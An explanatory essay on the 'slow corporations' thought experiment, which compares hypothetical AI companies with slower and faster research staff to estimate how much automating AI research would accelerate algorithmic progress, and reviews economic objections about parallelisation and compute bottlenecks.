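# The "slow corporations" thought experiment: how much would automating AI research speed up AI progress?

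## What does the thought experiment ask us to imagine, and what does it conclude?

The "slow corporations" thought experiment is an argument about how fast artificial intelligence would improve if AI systems took over the work of the people who now develop it. It compares three imaginary AI companies that have the same computer chips but different staff. The staff are far slower than real researchers at one company and far faster at another.

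An AI company can make its models more capable by using more compute, which is the computing power used to run experiments and to train and run models. It can also get more out of the compute it already has, through better training methods, network designs or data. This is called algorithmic progress. Researchers make it largely by trial and error. Someone has an idea, writes the code, trains a model to test it, and then tries to understand the result. This work needs both labour and compute, and automating it would directly multiply only the labour. The thought experiment is about how much faster algorithmic progress would be if AI did all the research at an AI company.

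Forecasters express the speedup as a progress multiplier. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), two members of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, define it as the number of weeks of work without AI help that would yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. If matching that week would take five weeks, the multiplier is 5. Neither side of the comparison may add much compute, so the multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, not the gains from buying more chips.

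Some people in the industry expect to learn the true figure soon. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will arrive by the end of 2028. He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor.

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland published the thought experiment in May 2025 as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, on the AI Futures Project's blog and the discussion forum LessWrong. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was the main author and made the numerical guesses; Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, helped with the writing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that uses intuition to lead its audience to a particular conclusion. He sometimes used the term critically, as with John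 Searle's "Chinese room", which he thought drew people towards a wrong answer. Greenblatt and Lifland apply it to their own argument, which relies on intuition rather than measurements of automated research. They ask readers to make a judgement about a slow company, and then ask what that judgement implies about a fast one.

### The three companies

NormalCorp is a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) a few years after 2025. SlowCorp is the same company with worse staff, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research. Greenblatt and Lifland give them these figures, measuring compute in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100-year is the work one H100 does in a year.

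| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Staff quality | All at the level of the median researcher at a frontier AI company | Like today's frontier AI companies after a rapid expansion | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
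| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

Each company runs 10 million H100s for one calendar year. The "working time" row shows how much time the staff experience during that year, and the row of chips adjusts the 10 million to the staff's pace. The slow company is therefore listed with 500 million chips and the automated one with only 200,000.

SlowCorp's employees work at a fiftieth of normal speed, so they do about a week's worth of work in a calendar year. Meanwhile, their chips do a full year of computing, as much as some 500 million chips would normally do in a week. AutomatedCorp's researchers work 50 times faster than humans, so they do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Relative to them, the chips run 50 times slower, as if the company had only 200,000. An experiment that runs for one calendar day takes about half an hour of working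 time for a SlowCorp researcher and 50 days for an AutomatedCorp researcher.

Greenblatt and Lifland call this speed of work serial speed, as distinct from the number of people working in parallel. The distinction matters because adding a second researcher cannot always replace having a faster one, especially when each step depends on the result of the last.

With headcount and working speed both counted, SlowCorp gets about 15 person-years of research done in the year, NormalCorp 4,000 and AutomatedCorp 10 million. Compute per researcher, adjusted for working speed, falls in the same order, from 625,000 chips at SlowCorp to 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp.

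The companies also differ in the quality of their staff. NormalCorp has a core of around 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the world's thousand best AI researchers, but it has hired fast, and most of its employees are closer to typical technology workers. Everyone at AutomatedCorp is exceptional, while everyone at SlowCorp is at the median for a frontier company. SlowCorp therefore lacks both stronger and weaker employees, though Greenblatt and Lifland think the lack of weaker ones matters less.

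Ten million H100s was a large but plausible number in 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million at the end of that year. AutomatedCorp has only 200,000, and OpenAI alone was using roughly 1.5 to 3 times that many when the thought experiment came out. We can picture AutomatedCorp as 200,000 of the best researchers imaginable working for 50 years with about half of OpenAI's 2025 chips.

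### From the slow company to the fast one

Greenblatt and Lifland first ask how long NormalCorp would need to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total algorithmic progress in at most about a tenth of its time. This is a judgement.
2. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes the same things as the step up from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Serial speed rises 50-fold in both. Headcount rises 50-fold in the second step and only 5-fold in the first. Staff quality improves in both, though not in quite the same way. All this follows from the table.
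3. The second step should therefore speed up progress at least about as much as the first. This is a judgement as well, since it assumes that extra labour does not lose most of its value just above the level that human companies happen to have.
4. So AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp.

Greenblatt's best guess is higher, at around 20 times. This is a third judgement, in addition to the other two, and he does not derive it from anything. The larger rise in headcount is the most obvious support in the table for going above 10.

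The opening guess of a tenth of a year falls between two extremes. If only labour mattered, and every hour of it counted the same, NormalCorp would catch up with SlowCorp in about a day and a half, because it has 250 times as much labour even before any allowance for quality. If only compute mattered, NormalCorp would need the entire year, because both companies use the same chips for the same time. The guess, a little over five weeks, therefore already assumes that compute matters a great deal. The conclusion does too, since Greenblatt expects AutomatedCorp to make about 20 times the progress with 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour.

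Greenblatt and Lifland say at the outset that someone who rejects the first premise can run the argument in reverse. A reader might think SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp because progress depends mostly on the chips, and a modest number of slow, competent people could keep them busy. That reader should expect only a limited gain from automation. If NormalCorp would need half its time to match SlowCorp, the same reasoning gives AutomatedCorp a minimum speedup of 2 instead of 10.

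The argument links two estimates, so how much we expect automation to speed up AI progress depends on how much we think a slower, smaller and less talented workforce would hold it back. Some people may believe both that losing speed, headcount and talent would cripple an AI company and that gaining them on an even larger scale would make little difference. Greenblatt and Lifland ask anyone who holds both beliefs to explain how they fit together. Most possible explanations are that speeding researchers up doesn't have an equal and opposite effect to slowing them down, or that a fixed stock of chips limits how much progress can speed up.

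### What readers have to set aside

Restating everything in staff time makes AutomatedCorp seem able to do things that no company could do within a calendar year. It could, for instance, spend a tenth of its 50 years on a single five-year training run using 50,000 H100s. In calendar time, that run would have to finish in about five weeks on 2.5 million H100s, which is possible only if the work can be split efficiently across that many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any such advantage from long training runs, as well as the opposite problem at SlowCorp, which would have to spread its work over 500 million chips to finish anything in a week.

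It is hard to consider SlowCorp's shortage of labour separately from its shortage of time. In the comments on LessWrong, one reader redescribed SlowCorp as 800 people who meet for one four-hour session a year, for 50 years, while 200,000 chips run in the background. The hours of work and the total compute are about the same as before. Yet the reader expected this SlowCorp to get much more done than the one-week version, because a training run does not generally go ten times faster on ten times as many chips; at some point, moving data around becomes the limit. Greenblatt suggested instead imagining that every company has 10 million chips, but SlowCorp's are magically 50 times faster and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. The reader replied that the networking equipment, the limits on collecting data from websites and the delivery of spare parts would all need the same magic. Greenblatt doubted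 that those things matter much to a single year of AI progress, though he was unsure about data collection. His view seems mostly right, but the exchange is still a reason for some caution about the first premise. A person who feels that SlowCorp would be hopeless may be reacting to the strangeness of doing everything in a week rather than to the shortage of labour that the example is meant to isolate.

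Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers don't think enough alike for it to make a big difference. Copies of an AI system could each be as good as the best human researcher and still do worse as a group than the best humans would, if they all tended to have the same ideas and miss the same ones.

### What the automated researchers cost to run

AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to run on, so Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its 10 million H100s to run them. That is 2 million chips for 200,000 researchers, or 10 each. Each researcher works at 50 times human speed, so running one at ordinary human speed would take a fifth of a chip.

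This assumes that much algorithmic progress has happened before the scenario begins, but it does not seem unreasonable compared with the human brain. Greenblatt and Lifland use rough estimates that put a second of human thought at between 10^14 and 10^15 arithmetic operations, which an H100 would perform in a tenth of a second to a full second. Their AI researcher's compute use falls within that range. They still expect training to take far more compute than a brain uses. They imagine about 10^28 operations to train the system, compared with roughly 10^24 for a human brain over a lifetime.

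The same efficiency means that experiments need less compute. AutomatedCorp might be able to train a model about as useful as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week on 100 H100s. Its researchers may have few chips each, but they can do much more with each chip than was possible in 2025.

The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 from working around the clock. The remaining factor of about 17 covers everything else, including better coordination and handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models, so the AI does not think 50 times faster than a person. The speed and the number of copies are essentially those of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, although Greenblatt reports getting similar figures independently. He grants that the first fully automated company might have fewer and slower researchers, so AutomatedCorp is best understood as that company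 somewhat later, once costs have fallen.

The table credits AutomatedCorp with the full 10 million H100-years, the same as NormalCorp, but a fifth of that goes to running its researchers, which leaves 8 million for experiments and training. The size of this deduction is uncertain. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the leading company devote only 6% of its compute to running automated researchers in 2027, on the reasoning that a larger share would leave it with plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments. For AutomatedCorp, 6% would mean 3 chips per researcher instead of 10. Even deducting the full fifth would not overturn the conclusion, since a 20-fold speedup would still be 16-fold if progress fell in strict proportion to the remaining compute.

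## Is speeding researchers up the mirror image of slowing them down?

The argument works only if going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp helps about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Losing speed, headcount or talent might hurt a company more than gaining it would help. Greenblatt and Lifland raise several such asymmetries and reply to them, and LessWrong readers added more.

### Adding more researchers

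A research project usually gets less out of each extra person, because people duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results and spend more time on coordination. Economists often model this by raising the factor by which headcount grows to a power, called the parallelisation exponent, to get the factor by which output grows. Five times as many researchers produce five times as much if the exponent is 1, but only about 2.2 times as much if it is 0.5.

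The exponent may itself fall as a company grows, in which case going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 would be a worse bargain than going from 800 to 4,000. Greenblatt and Lifland built a correction for this into the example by making the first rise in headcount 5-fold and the second 50-fold. The two are worth about the same if the exponent drops from 0.7 to 0.3:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Counting the 50-fold difference in speed but not any change in quality, each step multiplies labour by roughly 150 to 160. This is a large concession to sceptics, because if the exponent stayed at 0.7, AutomatedCorp's bigger workforce alone would contribute a factor of about 15.

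In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader accepted the model but thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. The reader argued that large projects are hard to manage and that a thousand AI research groups working in parallel might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. The person who replied discounted the extra staff with an exponent of 0.4, which they called about the harshest penalty they had heard of and thought might come from studies of software engineering. Even with that penalty, a 50-fold increase in staff would count as about a 5-fold increase, and the staff would still work 50 times faster.

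Most of AutomatedCorp's extra labour therefore comes from speed, which limits how much doubts about the value of extra headcount can lower the estimate of its progress. If the additional 196,000 researchers contributed nothing, AutomatedCorp would have 50 times NormalCorp's labour instead of about 160 times. It would still make progress about six times as fast as NormalCorp, assuming progress rises as a fixed power of labour, with the power set so that SlowCorp is ten times slower than NormalCorp.

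Even a low exponent may overstate how much very large workforces can produce. With an exponent of 0.3, every doubling of staff raises output by 23%, however many people the company already has. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In his example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. So there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at any moment. Trammell calls anything that raises this limit, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, "parallelization technology".

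Trammell sees two causes of the ceiling in AI research. First, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making each one shorter. Second, researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from one another and combine their results. He thinks AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without any training period. But he expects that to raise the ceiling once, by a lot, rather than remove it. It is also a weakness at present that the copies are so similar. Einstein and Bohr, he suggests, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have done.

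Trammell is mainly concerned with what happens after automation, when better software lets a company run ever more AI researchers on the same chips. Many forecasters think this could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate without any growth in hardware. If parallelisation technology improves as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling makes no difference. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

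Researchers have barely studied which case holds. Trammell proposes testing this by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time, then finding the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. The problem could be, for example, making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train. Until someone does this at scale, we can't say whether 200,000 researchers is above the ceiling.

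His point about waiting for experiments also applies to speeding researchers up, so the six-fold figure is not a safe minimum. AutomatedCorp's researchers would experience a long wait for each result. One commenter described automation as having more people who can think for longer between experiments, and tentatively judged that the returns to longer thinking diminish steeply. SlowCorp's staff, by contrast, would get results before they had time to think. Losing the first hours of thought about an experiment would plausibly slow progress more than gaining several extra weeks would speed it up.

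### A week of work and a year of work

Researchers need time to settle into a project, and they lose time when they switch between tasks, so they may get much more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week. If so, SlowCorp would look worse than its shortage of labour alone would make it.

Greenblatt suggests avoiding this problem by ignoring start-up costs, or by giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. Another option is to remove the deadline and ask how long SlowCorp would need to match NormalCorp. He adds that 50 years might likewise be more than 50 times as useful as one year, because researchers would lose less time to starting and switching projects. He still expects the gap between a week and a year to matter more than the gap between one year and 50, given how people work in practice.

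He is probably right about that, but readers can check how much it affects their own estimates. Under the same fixed-power rule as before, doubling SlowCorp's working time should raise the opening guess for the share of its time NormalCorp needs to match SlowCorp only from a tenth to about a seventh. Anyone whose estimate changes much more than that was mostly reacting to how short a week is, and would do better with the two-week version.

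### Losing the best people

If a few people with excellent judgement account for much of a company's progress, losing them all could be disastrous for SlowCorp, while gaining thousands more like them might help AutomatedCorp by a smaller amount.

Greenblatt agrees that the best researchers matter more than the median, and describes a version that would treat both companies alike. Everyone at SlowCorp would become worse, and everyone at AutomatedCorp better, by the gap in ability between a frontier company's median researcher and its best few. SlowCorp's best researchers would then be only at the median, and AutomatedCorp's best would be far beyond any human. He decided against this version because abilities outside the human range are harder to imagine. He also expects early automated research to involve many copies at about the level of the best humans, rather than a human-like spread with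 a few superhuman researchers at the top.

These are good reasons to keep the example simple, but they don't remove the asymmetry. Greenblatt adjusts the numbers for the falling value of extra staff but not for staff quality. Readers can make that adjustment themselves by giving SlowCorp back its share of top people. NormalCorp has perhaps 200 of the world's thousand best AI researchers, so a company a fifth of its size would have about 40, each working at a fiftieth of normal speed. If that company still seems ten times slower than NormalCorp, the loss of talent had little effect on the estimate. If it seems only five times slower, then 5 is a better starting point for AutomatedCorp's speedup, and the improvement in its staff would add to that.

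### Methods that developed for a different mix of staff and chips

A commenter raised a harder objection by asking what SlowCorp's researchers would do with 625,000 H100s each. They couldn't put them to the natural use, a far larger training run, because SlowCorp has no more total compute than NormalCorp and its one week is shorter than an ordinary training run for a leading model. They would also have to use methods that other people developed for a field with many more researchers per chip. The commenter acknowledged that this ratio has changed enormously in the past, but it changed gradually, and researchers adapted along the way.

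If AI researchers had always been as slow and scarce as SlowCorp's, engineers would have spread the largest training runs over many more chips, so that each finished in a day. They would also have put far more effort into automating the search for good training settings and the analysis of how results change with scale. The commenter guessed that models which spend extra compute working out each answer would have arrived a year or two earlier. SlowCorp would still make slower progress in that world than AI companies do in ours, but it would do far better than if it were dropped suddenly into today's field, where the commenter expected it to collapse almost immediately.

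SlowCorp therefore performs poorly both because it has too little labour and because its methods don't suit that shortage. AutomatedCorp's abundant labour should speed it up, but its methods won't suit it unusually well, because it too inherits them from a field with a different mix of staff and chips. Those methods might even slow it down at first, although its researchers would have plenty of time to fix the problem. So the argument only supports a speedup that mirrors the loss from scarce labour. If NormalCorp is ten times faster than SlowCorp and unsuitable methods account for a factor of two, that speedup is 5-fold.

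Greenblatt suggests imagining SlowCorp with chips that run 50 times faster, which deals with part of this. A training run that normally takes three months would finish in less than two days. The variant in which SlowCorp's staff meet for four hours a year over 50 years has a similar effect, since a year's worth of finished experiments would be waiting at each meeting. The reader who proposed it still expected that company to do much worse than AutomatedCorp. Neither change gives SlowCorp the tools and habits of a field that developed with few researchers.

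The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp whose whole field developed under its limits. The commenter tried to imagine one but could only say "who even knows what that world looks like". This is a serious problem for an intuition pump, which needs a case that people have intuitions about. It makes the opening guess of a tenth much less reliable, and correcting that guess would probably lower the estimated speedup, though this doesn't show that automation would bring only a small one.

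### The slow aliens

Greenblatt also argues more generally for symmetry. The benefits of better labour must run out eventually. Researchers who had done all the useful theory and always knew which experiment to run next would gain little from working faster. But we don't know how far we are from that point, and we have no particular reason to think we are close.

Greenblatt asks us to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us. Their AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and they have about as much compute as we do. These aliens could run the same thought experiment with one of their own companies as NormalCorp, and their AutomatedCorp would resemble our NormalCorp. An alien might claim that faster researchers would hardly help because labour had just reached the point where more of it is useless. We can see that this alien would be wrong, and we might be making the same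 mistake about our own AutomatedCorp. Without evidence that returns fall off at the human level in particular, he concludes, we should expect the step from our NormalCorp to our AutomatedCorp to speed up progress about as much as the step from the aliens' NormalCorp to ours.

General patterns from other fields would not count as such evidence, because the aliens could cite them too. A detailed understanding of how AI research works might count, for instance if it showed that companies already use their compute almost as well as anyone could. Greenblatt doubts that anyone could be confident of this without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

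The alien argument partly avoids the problem of unsuitable methods, since the aliens' field would have developed around slow researchers. But it supports only the claim that the two steps are about the same size. We would still have to estimate that size, and our intuitions about how fast the aliens' AI would improve are no better than our intuitions about how fast AI would improve at a SlowCorp that had adapted to its limits.

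Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks we do have some evidence about our own position. In the comments on his *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), he answered an earlier version of the argument, in which the aliens were only ten times slower than us. He reasoned that if progress depends on running enough large experiments, the aliens would not want more compute, because they couldn't write the code to use what they had. Human researchers do ask for more compute. AI companies also pay top researchers very high salaries, which suggests that they want more talent too. So neither input is so scarce today that the other has become useless. It might be a strange coincidence that labour helps a great deal up to our level and not much beyond it, but on this view we could at least confirm it by looking at what companies want.

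Davidson then conceded, against his own answer, that the aliens probably would want more compute, because they could use it for automated searches over network designs or to run all their experiments at a large scale. Evolution, after all, made progress by trial and error with almost no thought. He called the alien case probably the best argument against his view, but not a devastating one, since a defender could insist that extra compute would be useless to the aliens. If he is right that they would want it, our own demand for compute doesn't distinguish us from them. The high salaries, if they reflect the value of the work, are evidence that more labour still helps at our level. One commenter doubted even that, suggesting that famous researchers are valuable partly because they attract investors. In any case, what companies will pay for one more good researcher or chip is weak evidence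 of what 150 times as much labour would do.

Davidson also considered how someone might build a fall in returns directly into a model, on the assumption that researchers have to run experiments one after another and can speed them up only so far. He offered a formula of roughly this kind, where L is labour and E is the number of experiments:

progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

When the second term is far below 1,000, progress rises almost in proportion to research effort. When it is far above 1,000, each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount of progress. To make slow aliens much worse off than us while leaving us little to gain from automation, we would have to choose a constant that puts the change between these two patterns close to our own level. Davidson thought this was cherry-picking. He also pointed out that, in other sciences, the same formula would make it pointless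 to expand research beyond a certain size, which has never happened. He still expected progress to be slowed somewhat by the need to run experiments in sequence.

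## Would a fixed supply of computing power cap the speedup?

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt explains an objection to his own argument using the example of a farmer with a fixed plot of land. Cutting the farmer's water by a factor of 100 would greatly reduce the wheat harvest, but increasing it by the same factor would raise the harvest only a little. NormalCorp presumably divides its money between staff and chips in roughly the best proportion, and SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp are both far from that balance. If labour is like water and compute is like land, SlowCorp will suffer badly from its lack of labour, while AutomatedCorp will gain little from its surplus because it has no more chips than NormalCorp.

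Economists describe such cases with the CES model, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". In his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson applies it to AI research. Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute and L is labour:

Y = [0.5 × K^rho + 0.5 × L^rho]^(1/rho)

The two halves in the formula give the inputs equal weight. The parameter rho sets how easily one input can replace the other. When rho is 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so extra labour always helps, though by less and less. When rho is below 0, the inputs are harder to substitute for each other, and a fixed supply of compute caps the speed of progress however much labour is added.

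Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour changes 50-fold, the same factor by which working speed differs from each company to the next. The figures below are a new calculation that neither Greenblatt nor Davidson published.

| rho | 50 times less labour | 50 times more labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 times slower | 7.1 times faster | None |
| -0.2 | 10 times slower | 4.9 times faster | 32 times faster |
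| -0.4 | 14 times slower | 3.5 times faster | 5.7 times faster |

The slowdown and the speedup are the same size only when rho is 0. When rho is -0.2, SlowCorp is ten times slower than NormalCorp in the model, which matches Greenblatt's initial guess, but AutomatedCorp is less than five times faster than NormalCorp.

The gap widens if we count headcount as well as speed, so that each step multiplies labour by roughly 150 to 160. If we adjust the formula's weights to keep SlowCorp exactly ten times slower, AutomatedCorp is about 10 times faster than NormalCorp when rho is 0, about 3.3 times faster at -0.2 and about 1.8 times faster at -0.4, before any allowance for its better staff. Even a slightly negative rho would seriously weaken the argument.

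### A figure from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses an estimate of rho from US manufacturing because it lacks a good one for AI research. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. This elasticity measures how readily companies switch from one input to another when relative prices change. It equals 1/(1 − rho), so 0.7 corresponds to a rho of about -0.4. Epoch AI concluded that with a value this low, a software intelligence explosion would stall before software became even ten times more efficient. It added that, of all software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal.

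Davidson thinks rho is more likely to be between -0.2 and 0 for AI research. The economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour per chip as NormalCorp. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or cleverer. Most cover short periods, before companies have reorganised production to suit their new mix of inputs, and studies of longer periods tend to find values closer to 0. Reorganising a factory might take years, but Davidson suggests fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

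He also finds the implied limits too low. At -0.4, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not make progress six times faster with today's chips. Davidson considers any limit below 10 implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every layer of the software. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers, but it is still a judgement about what vast amounts of labour could achieve. Readers of the thought experiment have to make the same kind of judgement, so his adds little independent support.

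His other reasons show that a number from manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, but not that rho is close enough to 0 for the mirror image to hold. Within his preferred range, AutomatedCorp could be ten times faster than NormalCorp or only about three times faster.

### Bob and the abacus

In the comments on Davidson's note, Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. He imagined a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as good as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob applied the formula to his own situation with a rho of -0.4, he would conclude that billions of superintelligences could make AI progress only a few times faster than he does. Yet researchers in our world already make progress much faster than that. Because the formula treats both inputs alike, Greenblatt also imagined a world with all of today's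 AI researchers but only a man with an abacus as their computer. They could wrongly conclude that modern chips would hardly help them.

Davidson answered that the formula can't be applied this way to either world, because it assumes a field that starts with neither input as a hard limit. The demand for both chips and talent suggests that AI research in our world meets this condition, but Bob already has far more compute than he can use. This is a fair defence of Davidson's starting point, but Greenblatt's argument from history is harder to answer.

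The compute available for AI research has grown more than ten million times since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. Greenblatt estimated that the number of people working on frontier AI had grown only 1,000 to 10,000 times. If rho were far below 0, this imbalance should have made labour the hard limit by now, and companies would have little use for more chips. This also counts against the idea that NormalCorp sits at a special point of balance. Greenblatt adds that companies can't buy much faster or better employees at any price, so we can learn little from their present mix of staff and chips about what such employees would be worth.

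Davidson found the historical argument against the simple formula persuasive and became more confident that rho is above -0.2. Greenblatt could still think of a model that fits the history and caps the speedup. In this model, more compute always helps, but more labour helps only until the experiments can't be designed any better. He called the model somewhat plausible, though it has the odd implication that a field which kept expanding both inputs would eventually get nothing from extra labour.

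### Experiments close to full scale

A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, at a given level of AI capability. Davidson's note uses this to argue that the supply of experiments isn't really fixed. But the experiments that matter may be near-frontier experiments, which use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest training runs. If such an experiment needs 1% of that compute, the number a company can run is:

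E = 100 × total compute for experiments / compute for the largest training run

Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they make the largest run and the experiments more efficient by the same proportion. More chips don't raise it either if the largest run grows just as fast. Davidson guesses that E has fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour has grown perhaps tenfold after adjusting for duplicated work and the lower quality of later recruits. Because this shift is so modest, extra labour would still be useful today even if rho were -0.4, so the seven orders of magnitude are no longer evidence against a strong bottleneck.

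Davidson originally dismissed this version of the objection. He argued that if near-frontier experiments were essential, the fall in their number should have slowed algorithmic progress, and it had not. He took the objection more seriously in his later exchanges with Greenblatt. Taking it more seriously seems right, since the growing number of researchers could have made up for a small fall in E.

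When the thought experiment came out, a commenter on LessWrong called its use of the seven orders of magnitude a "strawman" for ignoring near-frontier experiments. Greenblatt first replied, with low confidence, that experiments can be far smaller than the largest training run and still be large in absolute terms. He found it implausible that their results would not carry over to larger models. The commenter asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models, or taught models to use tools, by experimenting only on systems the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Those systems may have been too weak for such experiments to reveal anything.

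Another commenter pointed out that researchers have published many ideas that worked on small models and then failed on large ones, and guessed that companies usually test a new method with at least a hundredth of the compute they eventually plan to use. Greenblatt responded that, in its strong form, this view would make all past algorithmic progress irrelevant to more powerful AI, even though developers still build on methods that are many years old. The commenter agreed that the old gains still count, but thought that each new one takes more resources to find.

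Greenblatt also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller training run, of around 10^25 operations, and carry out many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would cut training compute by a factor of about 1,000, equivalent to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The objector accepted that this might be a sensible strategy. AutomatedCorp would recover four years of progress in about ten weeks at 20 times the normal pace, but it would need closer to ten months at 5 times, so the strategy is much less attractive to anyone who already expects a modest speedup.

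### What companies' spending shows

Wages at AI companies have risen while the price of computing has fallen steeply. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used this idea in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year.

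With raw compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. Anything above 1 means the inputs can replace each other well enough to avoid a hard limit. In the formula above, 2.58 corresponds to a rho of about 0.6. With equal weights, a 50-fold rise in labour would make progress nearly 19 times faster, while a 50-fold fall would make it less than three times slower. This is the reverse of the wheat example, because adding labour changes the speed of progress more than removing it does.

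When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with near-frontier experiments, their estimate of the elasticity fell to -0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labour adds nothing without more experiments. The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If we count units of compute, they appear to have switched to an input that was getting cheaper, but if we count experiments, they appear to have kept depending on one that was getting more expensive.

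The data don't show which version is right, mainly because they include no separate measurements of research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

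The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. However, the difference between 0.89 and 1 is within the margin of error. An estimate of 0.89 corresponds to a rho of about -0.12, in the middle of Davidson's range.

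Spending also affects the weights in the formula, which can matter as much as rho. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the CES model with rho at 0 and slightly more weight on labour. A 160-fold rise in labour would speed progress up about 16 times, not far from Greenblatt's guess of 20. Ho and Whitfill, in an analysis for Epoch AI, give compute about two thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of research spending. The same rise in labour would then speed progress up only about 5 times, even though compute sets no upper limit in either case.

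### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the dispute is about whether researchers can find the most valuable improvements without large experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) argues that they mostly can't. Josephson and colleagues separated improvements that help at every scale from "compute-dependent" ones, which help little or even do harm until a model is large. They tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Three that help at every scale had the same combined effect as using 3.5 times as much compute. By comparison, published estimates for the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, are 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent improvements might account for 99% of the historical gains.

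A commenter on LessWrong replied that the transformer and the two other largest advances in the study first appeared in experiments that used about as much compute as one H100 provides in an hour. An improvement that is worth more at large scale can still be visible, or predictable, at small scale. OpenAI, for example, forecast aspects of GPT-4's performance from training runs with a thousandth of the compute. The only compute-dependent method the team tested was multi-query attention, which saves memory when a finished model is running. They measured its effect on training, where nobody would expect it to help much.

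These objections refute the claim that discovering the biggest advances required large-scale experiments. But the commenter conceded that large single advances are probably the easiest to spot early, and that the methods companies now keep secret may be harder to predict from small tests. Another reader noted that if improvements help more at larger scales, then growing compute has helped sustain the past pace of algorithmic progress, and holding compute fixed would slow that progress.

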